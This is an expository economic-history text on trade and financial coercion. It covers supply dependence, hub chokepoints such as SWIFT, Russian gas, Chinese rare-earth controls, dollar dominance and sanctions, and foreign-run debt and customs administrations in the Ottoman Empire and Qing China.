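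The same arithmetic favours a target that can find even a modest alternative. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant supplier's power falls quickly when its control drops from 95% to 85%. With σ = 5, that drop reduces the target's loss from 53% to 38%. When an alternative grows from 1% to 10% of the market, the loss falls from 68% to 44%, and growth to 20% reduces it only to 33%. These figures make sense for a single input, such as payment services, because no country spends 90% of its income on one foreign supplier. They show how much of the input's usefulness a country would lose. The damage to the whole economy depends on how much other activity needs that input.

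Their result also depends on how well the alternative can replace the original. At σ = 1.5, a rival with 10% of the market leaves the loss at 99%, and one with 20% leaves it at 96%. In the formula, losses accelerate as control nears 100% only if σ is above 2. Below 2, most of the loss occurs well before control is complete, so a target gets little relief until it has replaced nearly everything. Their advice to build small alternatives therefore probably suits payments, where another network can carry the same transfer, better than a specialised metal with no close substitute.

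### Watching and closing a hub

Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. Much modern trade also runs through shared hubs, such as companies that carry payment messages or route data, and a government with authority over a hub can affect two countries that hardly trade with it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Hubs form because a network becomes more useful as more people join it and cheaper to run as it grows. These economies of scale make trade profitable, but they also leave countries without an alternative of their own.

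Farrell and Newman argued that a government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or to deny others access, the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. It could do so because SWIFT kept a data centre in the United States. In 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to stop serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions.

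To monitor traffic through a hub, a government needs legal authority over the hub and agencies that can use the data. To close the hub to others, it needs laws that let it order private firms to turn customers away, and those customers must have nowhere else to go. A government may be able to do one but not the other. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could read a great deal of foreign internet traffic because it passed through American companies, but it had no comparable legal means of cutting foreigners off. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, argues that whoever controls the only conduit holds a chokepoint, and that nobody does if there are several. This is a little too simple, since a second conduit is not much use unless it has room for the extra traffic.

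The theory explains how a government can do harm at a distance, but it explains less about whether that harm changes policy. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes Farrell and Newman on this point for not tracing how outside pressure passes through a country's institutions to a decision. Firms may be easier to influence than governments. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyze company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to the semiconductor controls by spending more on their own research, which in time gives them an alternative.

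In a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Weaponized World Economy", Farrell and Newman argued that the United States had lost its near monopoly on these methods. China had built its own system of export controls, partly on the American model, and the United States was now subject to such controls itself. Clayton and colleagues argue that if a dominant power uses its position unpredictably, others build alternatives despite the expense. Each departure makes the shared system less useful to those who remain, and the dominant power may end up poorer. Clayton and colleagues think it would do better to commit itself to limits.

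### Germany and south-eastern Europe in the 1930s

Germany was short of foreign currency, and after 1934 it conducted much of its trade with the region through clearing agreements. Bulgaria's central bank paid a Bulgarian tobacco exporter in leva and received a credit in Berlin that it could spend only on German goods. Germany often paid more than the world price, which Hirschman regarded as a way of buying influence. The growers could not find another customer on such terms, and the credits kept their value only as long as the trade continued.

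Later historians argued over whether Germany had used the system to exploit these countries. Ritschl (1991) found relevant figures in the German archives, including foreign-exchange balances that officials in Berlin drew up for 35 countries for 1938 to 1940. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) concluded from this evidence that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe had become dependent on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. After adjustment, the regional pattern of Germany's balances looked much like that of 1913, when Germany had neither clearing agreements nor a Nazi government.

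Ritschl's findings count against the idea that clever policy created the dependence or made it very profitable. They are weaker evidence against the influence effect itself, because a government that overpays to win influence will make no profit on the trade. Bulgaria would also have lost a lot by leaving the trade, whether its dependence came from German planning or from the disappearance of the Soviet market.

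Trade dependence alone did not secure obedience. On 23 March 1939, eight days after German troops entered Prague, Romania signed a treaty giving Germany a large role in developing its oil and agriculture. Romanian ministers had to consider Germany's army as well as its trade. Yugoslavia also depended heavily on the German market. Its government joined Germany's alliance on 25 March 1941, and army officers overthrew it two days later. Germany invaded on 6 April and then had to occupy the country, where it faced one of the largest resistance movements in Europe.

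### Russian gas and Germany in 2022

Germany itself was the dependent party in 2022. Before the invasion of Ukraine, it got about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes how Russia used this dependence. From the summer of 2021, its state gas company, Gazprom, held back almost 20% of the usual pipeline flow to Europe and kept Germany's largest gas store, which it controlled, nearly empty. The price rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the beginning of 2021 to almost €150 in December. In the spring of 2022, Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria because they refused to pay in roubles. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, from June and stopped it on 31 August. Meanwhile, Russia offered to open a second pipeline, Nord Stream 2. On 26 September,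 explosions wrecked both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one line of Nord Stream 2.

In March 2022 Moll, Schularick and several co-authors estimated that an immediate end to Russian gas supplies would cost Germany 1% to 3% of a year's output. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to calculate with mathematical models that did not really work. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to knowingly destroy its entire economy, and studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of up to 12%.

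The two sides disagreed about σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. If they could not replace it at all (σ = 0), output would fall in proportion to the gas supply. With σ at 0.05, still very low, a 20% cut in gas would lower output by only 2.7%, because gas made up about 1% of spending. But the same equation gives a loss of about 24% for a 40% cut, so Germany could manage with little substitution inside its factories only if imports made up much of the shortfall.

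Germany made up for the lost Russian gas. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the end of Russian supply removed gas equal to 41% of average consumption in 2019–21. Extra gas from other countries, some of it American gas landed at Dutch terminals, supplied 33% of that average, and consumption fell by 20%. Together these exceeded the loss, and Germany put some of the surplus into storage. Industry cut its gas use by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass dropped by nearly 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF made less ammonia in Germany, made more at its plants abroad and bought some on the world market. The German economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter.

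Moll and colleagues were judging their own forecast, and growth figures don't show what would have happened if Russian gas had kept flowing. Still, a 12% loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by 12%, which nobody believes. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecast had held up but noted that models like theirs assume prices still give people a reason to save gas, and governments often interfere with that.

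Russia seems to have gained some influence over German policy from the dependence before it closed the pipeline. The German government refused to stop the imports, and many observers thought it took a softer line on sanctions and on help for Ukraine because it feared retaliation. Moll and colleagues calculate that even if imports had stopped at the end of March 2022, German gas stores would have been about 25% full at the end of the next winter. If they are right, much of Russia's leverage rested on an overestimate of what a cut-off would cost Germany, which lasted only until the gas stopped and Germany found out what it could bear. The Russian army was at war in Ukraine but had no realistic way of enforcing a demand on Germany, a member of NATO. Gazprom lost its largest export market.

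### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines about 60% of the world's supply and refines 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. Case-by-case licensing allows both uses Farrell and Newman described, because exporters must tell Chinese officials who will use the metal, and the officials can then refuse to release it. Within weeks of the new requirement, Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for lack of magnets.

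A deep shortage of rare earths can do serious damage even though countries spend very little on them, as the equation from the gas debate shows. If an input accounts for 0.01% of spending, a round number chosen for illustration, and σ stays at 0.05, losing a fifth of the input reduces output by 0.04%, but losing half reduces it by 19%. A supplier with 91% of refining can cause a deep shortage.

China widened the controls in October 2025. It added five more elements and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done with semiconductors. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and China then suspended the October measures for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods. It also suspended for a year a rule, introduced only in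 September, that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. It would hardly have suspended the rule so soon without China's pressure, so this looks like a real concession. China made one too, because American tariffs threatened its exporters. Neither side threatened military force to back its demands.

On 9 November 2026 China extended the truce by two months, suspending its new rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, imposed in December 2024, is suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The analyst Bonnie Glaser told VOA that general licensing requirements for these minerals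 and a ban on sales to the American military remain. The April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths also remain in force, according to an unsigned newsletter, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The short extension lets China keep threatening to impose the new controls without suffering the consequences of doing so.

The threat has not given China a veto over American trade policy. On 25 November 2026, with the truce about to expire, the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity.

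How long the leverage lasts depends on vulnerability. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. Japan had started reducing its dependence earlier. After Chinese shipments faltered during a 2010 dispute over a detained fishing captain, Japan financed an Australian producer and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, which took most of a decade. Germany replaced most of its Russian gas within a year because other countries already produced gas for sale, but almost no refining of some heavier rare earths existed outside China in 2025.

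### How often sanctions work

Databases of sanctions offer a broader test than three cases. In the best-known one, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of about 200 episodes since the First World War. The rate was about half for modest aims, such as the release of a prisoner, and closer to 30% for larger ones. Wartime allies carried out a similar share of American requests in Elias's study, about a third, though the two figures measure different things.

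The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition in 1997 and accepted only five of its 40 successes. In 18 of the other 35, he concluded, the sender had got its way through the direct or indirect use of force. In most of the rest he found either no concession or a commercial dispute that he did not count as a sanction. His standard was strict, since he credited economic pressure only when no other explanation was plausible, but his review still suggests that military force produced some of the successes in the original count. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers many more cases between 1950 and 2016. Its success rate, which relies largely on how governments described the results, rose until about 1995 and then fell.

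These rates may understate the power of trade. A government that expects to lose heavily will often give in before anyone imposes a sanction, so the databases contain a disproportionate number of targets that had already decided they could bear the losses. Daniel Drezner studied American threats as well as sanctions, and found that many disputes ended at the threat stage and brought larger concessions on average than those that went on to sanctions. Clayton and colleagues face the same difficulty, since the strongest threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. But they also find that most threats are weak, either because the threatening country controls too little of the supply or because the target can easily buy elsewhere.

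The rates also depend on what counts as success. The political scientist David Baldwin argued that policy instruments of any kind almost never achieve full compliance, and that sanctions should be judged against the likely results and costs of the alternatives, including war. By that standard, a sanction that wins a small concession cheaply may be a better choice than an invasion that wins a large one.

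## The dollar as an instrument of power

The dollar is the busiest hub in the world economy. Companies outside the United States quote prices in dollars, central banks hold dollars as savings (which makes the dollar a reserve currency), and banks nearly everywhere need a way to pay in them. "Dollar hegemony" is a loose name for three advantages the United States gets from this. It may be able to borrow more cheaply than other countries. Foreigners trade with and lend to each other in a currency that only the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can create. American officials can also shut a bank or a state out of dollar payments. In recent years the evidence for cheaper borrowing has weakened a good deal, while Washington has shut out banks and states more often.

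### Cheaper borrowing

In 1965 Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then France's finance minister, complained of America's "exorbitant privilege", a phrase often credited to his president, Charles de Gaulle. Foreign central banks were accumulating dollars, some reluctantly, and in effect lending the United States the money its companies used to buy businesses abroad.

*From World Banker to World Venture Capitalist* (Gourinchas and Rey, 2005) measured the privilege by rebuilding America's foreign accounts at market prices from 1952 to 2004. After inflation, Americans earned 5.72% a year on what they owned abroad and paid foreigners 3.61% on what they owed, a gap of 2.11 percentage points. The gap was 0.26 points under the fixed exchange rates of the Bretton Woods system and 3.32 points from 1973 onwards. Some of the gap arose because the United States sold safe bonds to foreigners and bought shares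 and companies abroad, which pay more on average. Most of it arose because foreigners accepted lower returns than Americans earned on the same types of asset.

With a gap like this, a country can owe more than it owns and still receive more than it pays. If it owns A abroad at a return r_A and owes L at a return r_L, it comes out ahead as long as

L / A < r_A / r_L

Gourinchas and Rey put the limit at 1.30, using returns not adjusted for inflation, or 1.43 using only the years since 1973. The actual ratio in 2004 was 1.34. They also noted that almost all American debts were in dollars, while about 70% of American assets abroad were in other currencies. A 10% fall in the dollar would therefore transfer around 5.9% of a year's American output from the rest of the world to the United States.

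Researchers with better data have since found a much smaller gap between US returns on foreign investments and foreigners' returns on US investments. In *New Evidence on the US Excess Return on Foreign Portfolios*, Bertaut, Curcuru and colleagues (2024) used confidential Treasury surveys of individual shares and bonds and found a gap of 0.5 percentage points a year for 2005–2022, or 1.7 points without the pandemic years. The gap was −3.1 points in global crises and 3.3 at other times. This fits Gourinchas and Rey's later paper, *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, in which they argue that the United States insures the rest of the world by taking losses in bad times.

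Tabova and Warnock's *Exorbitant Changes in Three Parts* (2025) argues that even the small positive number is too high. In published totals for 2003–2022, the gap between what Americans earned abroad and what foreigners earned in the United States was 2.28 percentage points if foreigners had kept their 2003 mix of American shares and bonds, and 1.90 with the actual mix, since foreigners had bought more shares. Using compound returns instead of average returns reduced the gap to 0.64. (An investment that gains 10% and then loses 10% has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost 1%.) Calculated from individual securities, and allowing for when investors bought and sold, Americans' return abroad was 5.02% a year and foreigners' return in the United States was 5.03%. The study leaves out direct investment, such as foreign factories and subsidiaries, on which American companies still earn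 more than foreign companies earn in America, so the privilege may survive there.

Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025), in *The End of Privilege*, put America's net foreign position at minus 60% of annual output by late 2023. They attribute the decline mainly to soaring American share prices, which enriched foreign shareholders, so it is hardly a sign that foreigners were abandoning dollar assets. Earning more on foreign assets than is paid on foreign debts may not be peculiar to the country that issues the dollar. Nievas and Sodano (2024), in *Has the US exorbitant privilege become a rich world privilege?*, found that yields on foreign assets have risen relative to yields on foreign debts across the richest fifth of countries since 2000.

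Another measure is the yield investors give up to hold a dollar asset. Suppose a German government bond yields 2.5%, and a contract to convert the proceeds into dollars at a fixed rate adds 1.6 points, making 4.1% in dollars. If a US Treasury bond yields 3.9%, investors are giving up 0.2 points to hold it. If it yields 4.3%, the US government is paying 0.2 points extra. *Decoupling Dollar and Treasury Privilege* (Du, Keerati and Schreger, 2025) makes this comparison separately for government bonds and for nearly riskless bank rates. According to NBER's *Convenience Yields* (2026), a summary of their work, the dollar itself still earned a premium of about 0.2 points in 2021–2025, but the premium on five-year Treasury bonds averaged −0.26 points from 2021, meaning that on average investors no longer gave up yield to hold them. Du and colleagues attribute much of the decline in the Treasury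 premium to the amount of debt the US government has issued.

### Why foreigners trade with each other in dollars

About 60% of Turkey's imports are priced in dollars, but only 6% come from the United States. Across 43 countries, the share of imports priced in dollars was about 4.7 times the share that came from the United States. The equivalent multiple for the euro was 1.2. *Banking, Trade, and the Making of a Dominant Currency* (Gopinath and Stein, 2020) reports these figures and explains them by a feedback loop between trade pricing and banking.

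A Turkish household or firm that buys imports at dollar prices wants some savings in dollars, because those savings will buy a known quantity of goods. Turkish banks therefore offer dollar deposits. To back these deposits safely, the banks need borrowers who will repay in dollars, but too few local firms have dollar income. The banks must also lend to firms that earn only lira, which will accept the exchange-rate risk only if dollar loans are cheaper than lira loans. Cheap dollar loans give exporters a reason to set their prices in dollars, since dollar income lets them borrow more at the low rate. Their customers in other countries then see more of their imports priced in dollars and want more dollar savings.

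In the model, one of two currencies can come to dominate even if the economies behind them are the same size. The loop also involves governments, because a central bank that may have to rescue banks with dollar debts needs dollars of its own. Gopinath and Stein (2018), in *Trade Invoicing, Bank Funding, and Central Bank Reserve Holdings*, found that countries with more dollar-priced imports keep more of their reserves in dollars. This correlation fits the loop but doesn't show the direction of causation. If the theory is right, leaving the dollar is expensive for anyone who does it alone, whatever Washington does. The theory also allows for a sudden change, since the same loop could have favoured another currency. The pound was dominant until the early twentieth century.

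### Refusing dollars: sterling in 1956 and swap lines

In November 1956 the United States used Britain's need for dollars to press it to withdraw from Egypt. Britain, France and Israel had attacked Egypt after President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company. The Bank of England was selling gold and dollars to hold the pound at a fixed rate of $2.80, and it lost about $280 million that month, roughly an eighth of its reserves. The Eisenhower administration opposed the invasion and refused to lend. It also would not back a British request to the International Monetary Fund, and it held up emergency oil supplies until Britain agreed to leave. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, announced its withdrawal on 3 December and had its troops out before Christmas. The IMF approved $1.3 billion for Britain on 10 December.

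During the Suez crisis of 1956, American officials got Britain to reverse a military operation its cabinet badly wanted, without threatening force. No patron in the wars Elias studied could count on that much compliance. Pressure on sterling probably explains Britain's withdrawal better than it explains the ceasefire. When Britain agreed to the ceasefire on 6 November, it also faced Soviet threats, condemnation at the United Nations and a divided public, and the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, seems to have overstated the early losses of reserves to his colleagues. France had arranged IMF credit in October and was readier to fight on, but could not do so without the British. The American pressure ended when Britain complied, and the two countries soon repaired their relations.

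Since 2007 the Federal Reserve has supplied dollars in crises through swap lines, under which it lends dollars to a foreign central bank and takes that bank's currency as security. In the 2008 financial crisis it opened lines to 14 central banks, which owed it nearly $600 billion at the peak. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea each got access to $30 billion, while the Fed turned down Iceland, Indonesia and Peru. The political scientist J. Lawrence Broz found that the Fed favoured countries to which large American banks had lent heavily, so it seems to have been protecting American banks more than securing other countries' obedience. Five central banks, including the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, now have permanent lines.

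The Treasury's help for Argentina was more openly political. In October 2025 it arranged a $20 billion swap line for President Javier Milei's government. Before that month's congressional elections, Donald Trump said American generosity would end if Milei lost. Milei's party won, but nobody knows how many votes the warning changed, and Milei already sided with Washington.

### How a foreign payment comes under American law

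American control over payments reaches much further than the power to refuse loans, which hurts only countries that need them. Suppose a Turkish textile company owes a Brazilian cotton exporter $1 million. Neither company is American, and the cotton never enters the United States.

1. The Turkish company tells its bank in Istanbul to pay. The bank takes $1 million from the company's account.
2. The Istanbul bank holds its own dollars in an account at a bank in New York, known as a correspondent account. It sends that bank an instruction, usually over the SWIFT message network, to pay the exporter's bank in São Paulo.
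3. The New York bank passes the money to the São Paulo bank's correspondent, also in New York, through CHIPS, a private clearing system, or Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs.
4. The second New York bank credits São Paulo's account, and the São Paulo bank credits the exporter.

When a dollar payment passes through two New York banks, the dollars never leave the books of American institutions. Staff and software at both banks must check the names in the payment instruction against US Treasury lists and stop any payment that breaks sanctions. A foreign bank also breaks American law if it causes an American bank to break it, for example by deleting an Iranian name from the message. Hong Kong has its own dollar clearing system, but HSBC, which settles its payments, could not survive losing its American business.

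Since 2010 American law has also allowed the Treasury to order American banks to close the correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that does significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks, even if none of that business is in dollars. Lawyers call such measures secondary sanctions. A European bank then has to weigh its profit from Iranian customers against its ability to provide dollar services to all its other customers.

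### Banks that dealt with Iran

American prosecutors and regulators have fined foreign banks for handling payments for countries under American sanctions. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba, with Sudan accounting for most of the money. It was also barred for a year from clearing dollars for some of its business. Standard Chartered, a British bank, paid American agencies $667 million in 2012 and $947 million in 2019, largely over Iran.

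Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, when European governments were also refusing to buy, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump abandoned that agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union wanted to keep trading with Iran. The EU made it illegal for European companies to obey the American measures, but most large companies obeyed them. The French oil company Total, which said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, gave up a large gas project. The three governments set up INSTEX in 2019 to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

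A European law and three governments could not keep European firms in the Iranian market after Washington closed it. The dollar's power worked best on firms, but Iran itself enriched more uranium after 2018. In June 2025 the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

### Russia's reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia had prepared for American sanctions by cutting the dollar's share of its reserves to about 11%. This gave it little protection because it had moved much of the money into euros, and the EU joined the freeze. Most of the frozen assets were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and central banks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation* reports that 103 central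 banks have reserves there. SWIFT also acted under EU sanctions when it disconnected some Russian banks. The episode is therefore better evidence for the power of an alliance than for that of the dollar.

In 2022 Western governments armed Ukraine and froze Russia's central bank reserves, but did not send troops to fight. The freeze did not stop the war. The rouble fell by about a third in two weeks, then recovered as Moscow restricted withdrawals and went on selling oil and gas. Secondary sanctions had a more measurable effect. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry, and large Chinese banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments, although their government had not joined the sanctions. Smaller Chinese banks with no dollar business to lose took over some of the trade.

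### Attempts to leave the dollar

Governments that watched this have a motive to hold something other than dollars, and the figures show how far they have moved. *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?* in Berliner Zeitung reports the IMF's reserve shares. BOFIT's *The yuan's share in international FX trading continues to grow* (2025) reports the trading shares from a survey by the Bank for International Settlements. Trading shares add up to 200% because each trade involves two currencies.

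| | Dollar | Euro | Renminbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank reserves, March 2026 | 57.18% | 20.04% | 1.98% |
| Central bank reserves, June 2026 | 56.70% | 20.60% | 2.11% |
| Currency trading, April 2022 | 88.4% | 30.6% | 7% |
| Currency trading, April 2025 | 89.2% | 28.9% | 8.5% |

The dollar's share of reserves has fallen some 14 points in 27 years, from about 71% in 1999. Short-term movements mean less. The share fell by 1.47 points in the second quarter of 2025, but almost entirely because the dollar lost value against other currencies, according to the IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, central banks' dollar holdings stayed at $7.5 trillion, but the dollar's share slipped because their euro holdings rose by nearly $100 billion, mostly through purchases.

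Those who see a slow erosion of the dollar's position can also point to gold, which the IMF shares leave out. According to the World Gold Council, an industry body, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice the yearly average of the previous decade, and some 860 tonnes in 2025. Foreign courts cannot reach gold that a government holds in its own vault. Hinge's November 2026 report in *Working group minutes* describes central banks considering gold, emerging-market assets and shares as ways to diversify. Emerging-market currencies made up 29% of currency trading in 2025, up from less than 10% in the 2000s, according to the BIS's *Renminbi propels the growth of EME currency trading* (2025).

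Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue instead, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), that the dollars have only moved to other holders. They say Asian governments now accumulate foreign assets through state banks and pension funds, which the IMF's figures miss. Chinese banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, about as much as China's central bank holds. According to China's own disclosures, about 70% of its commercial banks' foreign-currency assets abroad are in dollars, compared with 55% of its official reserves in 2019. If Setser and Etra are right, China has become more exposed to American financial pressure through its banks.

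The alternatives to the dollar are small or would not really replace it. CIPS, the system China opened in 2015 to clear payments in its own currency, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or very roughly $100 billion per working day. CHIPS, the dollar equivalent, clears close to $2 trillion a day. China also restricts the flow of money across its border, which makes foreigners wary of holding much of its currency. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has discussed trading in members' own currencies. In 2024 Trump threatened its members with 100% tariffs if they created a common currency. India said around the group's September 2026 summit that no such proposal was under discussion.

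Dollar stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a dollar each. They bypass correspondent banks, but they also spread the use of the dollar, and the largest issuers have frozen tokens at the request of American authorities. The European Council on Foreign Relations puts stablecoin turnover at around $300 billion a day and considers that negligible beside the $9.6 trillion a day in currency trading. It is about 3%, and much of it is probably speculation in cryptocurrencies.

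Judged by total use, the stronger case is that the dollar has no near substitute. But a government under sanctions needs only a few banks willing to handle its oil money, so even a small alternative can help it a great deal, as Clayton and colleagues argue about payment systems in general. Russian officials say that roubles and yuan now settle over 90% of their trade with China. Russia can manage with these currencies because China makes most of what Russia wants to buy. A smaller country whose suppliers want dollars would find it much harder to do without them.

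## Foreign-run revenue services in the Ottoman Empire, China and the Caribbean

In some countries in the nineteenth century, foreign creditors or their governments put foreign officials in charge of taxes when the state stopped paying its debts, because there was no payment network to cut it off from. This arrangement, in which foreign creditors or people acting for them run a state's revenues, is called foreign financial control. The country kept its ruler and army but could not freely spend the taxes the foreigners collected.

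### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, soon after the Crimean War began, and kept borrowing for two decades. *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)* (Ecchia, 2010) reports that the government spent most of the money on the army and on payments for earlier loans. Investors would buy Ottoman bonds only far below their face value, so between 1854 and 1874 the government promised to repay about 242 million liras and received about 128 million, or 53%. (A lira was worth slightly less than a pound.) At that price, a bond paying 5% a year on its face value cost the treasury 9.5% a year on the money it received.

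By 1874–75 debt payments came to more than half of regular revenue, and the Ottoman government could keep them up only with new loans. European investors stopped lending after the financial crash of 1873. In October 1875 the government announced that it would pay only half of the interest in cash, and in 1876 it stopped paying.

The Ottoman Empire settled with its creditors in December 1881, after losing a war with Russia. Under the Decree of Muharrem, the bondholders gave up nearly half of the nominal debt. In return, Sultan Abdul Hamid II handed a list of taxes to a new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, which would keep them until it had paid off the rest. These included the salt monopoly, the stamp and spirit duties, the fish tax, the silk tithe of certain districts and the tribute of several provinces. A council of seven ran the administration. French, German, Austrian and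 Italian bondholders each had a member, British and Dutch bondholders shared one, and the Ottoman side and the Ottoman Bank (a British and French company) had one each. The administration employed several thousand people, most of them Ottoman subjects.

At first the government received nothing from any increase in these taxes, so it had little reason to spend money on catching salt smugglers. An amendment in 1903 fixed the yearly payment on the old debt and gave the government three quarters of the remaining revenue. The government then did more to stop smuggling, and revenue grew faster. Over the administration's first 30 years, revenue from the indirect taxes it ran rose by 176%.

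The government pledged further taxes with each new loan. The administration also collected the money that guaranteed foreign railway companies a minimum income for each kilometre of line. Ecchia puts the administration's share of state revenue on the eve of the First World War at about a third. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017), an encyclopedia article, reports a budget for June 1914 in which half the total, about 14 million of 28 million liras, went to the administration. The estimates may differ partly because their totals include different revenue. Ecchia's table gives the central government 31 million liras in 1913–14 without the ceded taxes, and adding the 14 million to that total would make the administration's share 31%.

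Foreign control made borrowing cheaper for the Ottoman government. Between 1881 and 1914 it received 89% of the face value of its loans, so a 5% bond cost it about 5.6% a year. Borrowing would probably have become somewhat cheaper anyway, since interest rates in Europe fell for much of the period. The bondholders also did well. From 1882 to 1913 the empire paid its foreign creditors an average of £3.7 million a year and borrowed £1.8 million a year from them. Before the default, it had borrowed more than it paid. Railways raised revenue from the grain tithe in the provinces they reached, but not by enough to cover the government's guarantees to the railway companies. Ecchia suspects that easy credit also weakened the government's will to reform. By the early 1910s its finances were about as bad as before the bankruptcy.

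Historians disagree about how foreign the institution was. Şen argues in *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)* that Ottoman officials, bondholders and foreign governments shaped the administration together, and that it became part of the Ottoman state. That fits the decree, which the government negotiated and benefited from.

The Ottoman government lost control most clearly over import duties, because trade treaties, not the decree, required the powers' consent to raise them. In 1907 the powers allowed an increase from 8% to 11%, but required the government to spend three quarters of the extra money on reforms in Macedonia and give the rest to the Debt Administration. In 1914, while cutting officials' salaries to avoid bankruptcy, it asked for another four percentage points. Britain and Germany refused because of a dispute over the Baghdad Railway.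 A government that short of money would surely have raised the duty if it could, so the import duties pass the working test applied to Argentina.

The creditors' governments did not occupy the empire to enforce the 1881 settlement, though they had navies close by. In November 1901, in a separate dispute over private claims, the French navy seized the customs houses on the island of Mytilene until the sultan agreed to pay.

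In August 1914 the Ottoman government suspended its debt payments, including those to the Debt Administration. The administration's French and British members expected a government that couldn't pay its army to stay out of the war, so they tried to stop it from taking back the ceded taxes. The finance minister, Cavid Bey, was also reluctant to offend creditors he expected to need afterwards. But Germany offered five million liras in gold, and in November the empire entered the war against Britain and France. Its creditors had held a third or more of its revenue but could not keep it out of the war, because a rival lender was willing to replace them.

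In March 1915 the Debt Administration agreed to help the government issue paper money, partly because the Administration feared losing its taxes altogether. About 160 million liras of it had entered circulation by 1918. The peace settlement of 1923 divided the old debt among the empire's successor states, which were still paying it in the middle of the century. The Turkish republic did not let foreign creditors collect its taxes again.

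### The Chinese Maritime Customs Service

The Chinese service began as an emergency measure. In September 1853 Small Sword rebels seized Shanghai and drove out the Qing dynasty's customs collectors. Foreign diplomats feared that the treaty system would break down if nobody taxed the trade, so in 1854 they had foreign inspectors collect the duties. According to Horowitz, in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*, this worked well enough for local officials to keep it after the rising collapsed. After the Second Opium War, the Qing government adopted the service as its own. Its first Inspector General was Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British consular official.

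The Qing had good reasons to employ foreigners in the customs service. The foreigners only worked out how much duty each foreign ship owed, and merchants paid the money into Chinese customs banks. Because the service reported its assessments directly to Beijing, the central government knew how much its provincial officials should have received, and it controlled customs revenue more firmly than any other tax.

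Lay misjudged his position. In 1862 he bought a flotilla of steam gunboats for the government's war against the Taiping rebels, and signed an agreement with its British commander that the commander would take orders only from him. He also threatened to take over the collection of duties. The Qing dismissed him in 1863 and sent the ships back to Britain. His deputy, Robert Hart, replaced him and told the staff in 1864 that they belonged to "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". Hart had nearly complete power over his employees but was careful to respect the ministers above him, who used him as an adviser for three decades. Customs revenue paid for much of their programme of military and industrial modernisation.

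China had to pay an indemnity after losing a war to Japan in 1895, and another after foreign armies put down the Boxer rising in 1900. It borrowed abroad to pay them and pledged customs revenue as security, so foreign governments now cared who ran the customs service. Britain obtained a promise that the next Inspector General would be British. The Qing could still resist, and in 1906 they reduced the service's influence by moving it from the foreign ministry to a new revenue bureau, despite diplomats' protests.

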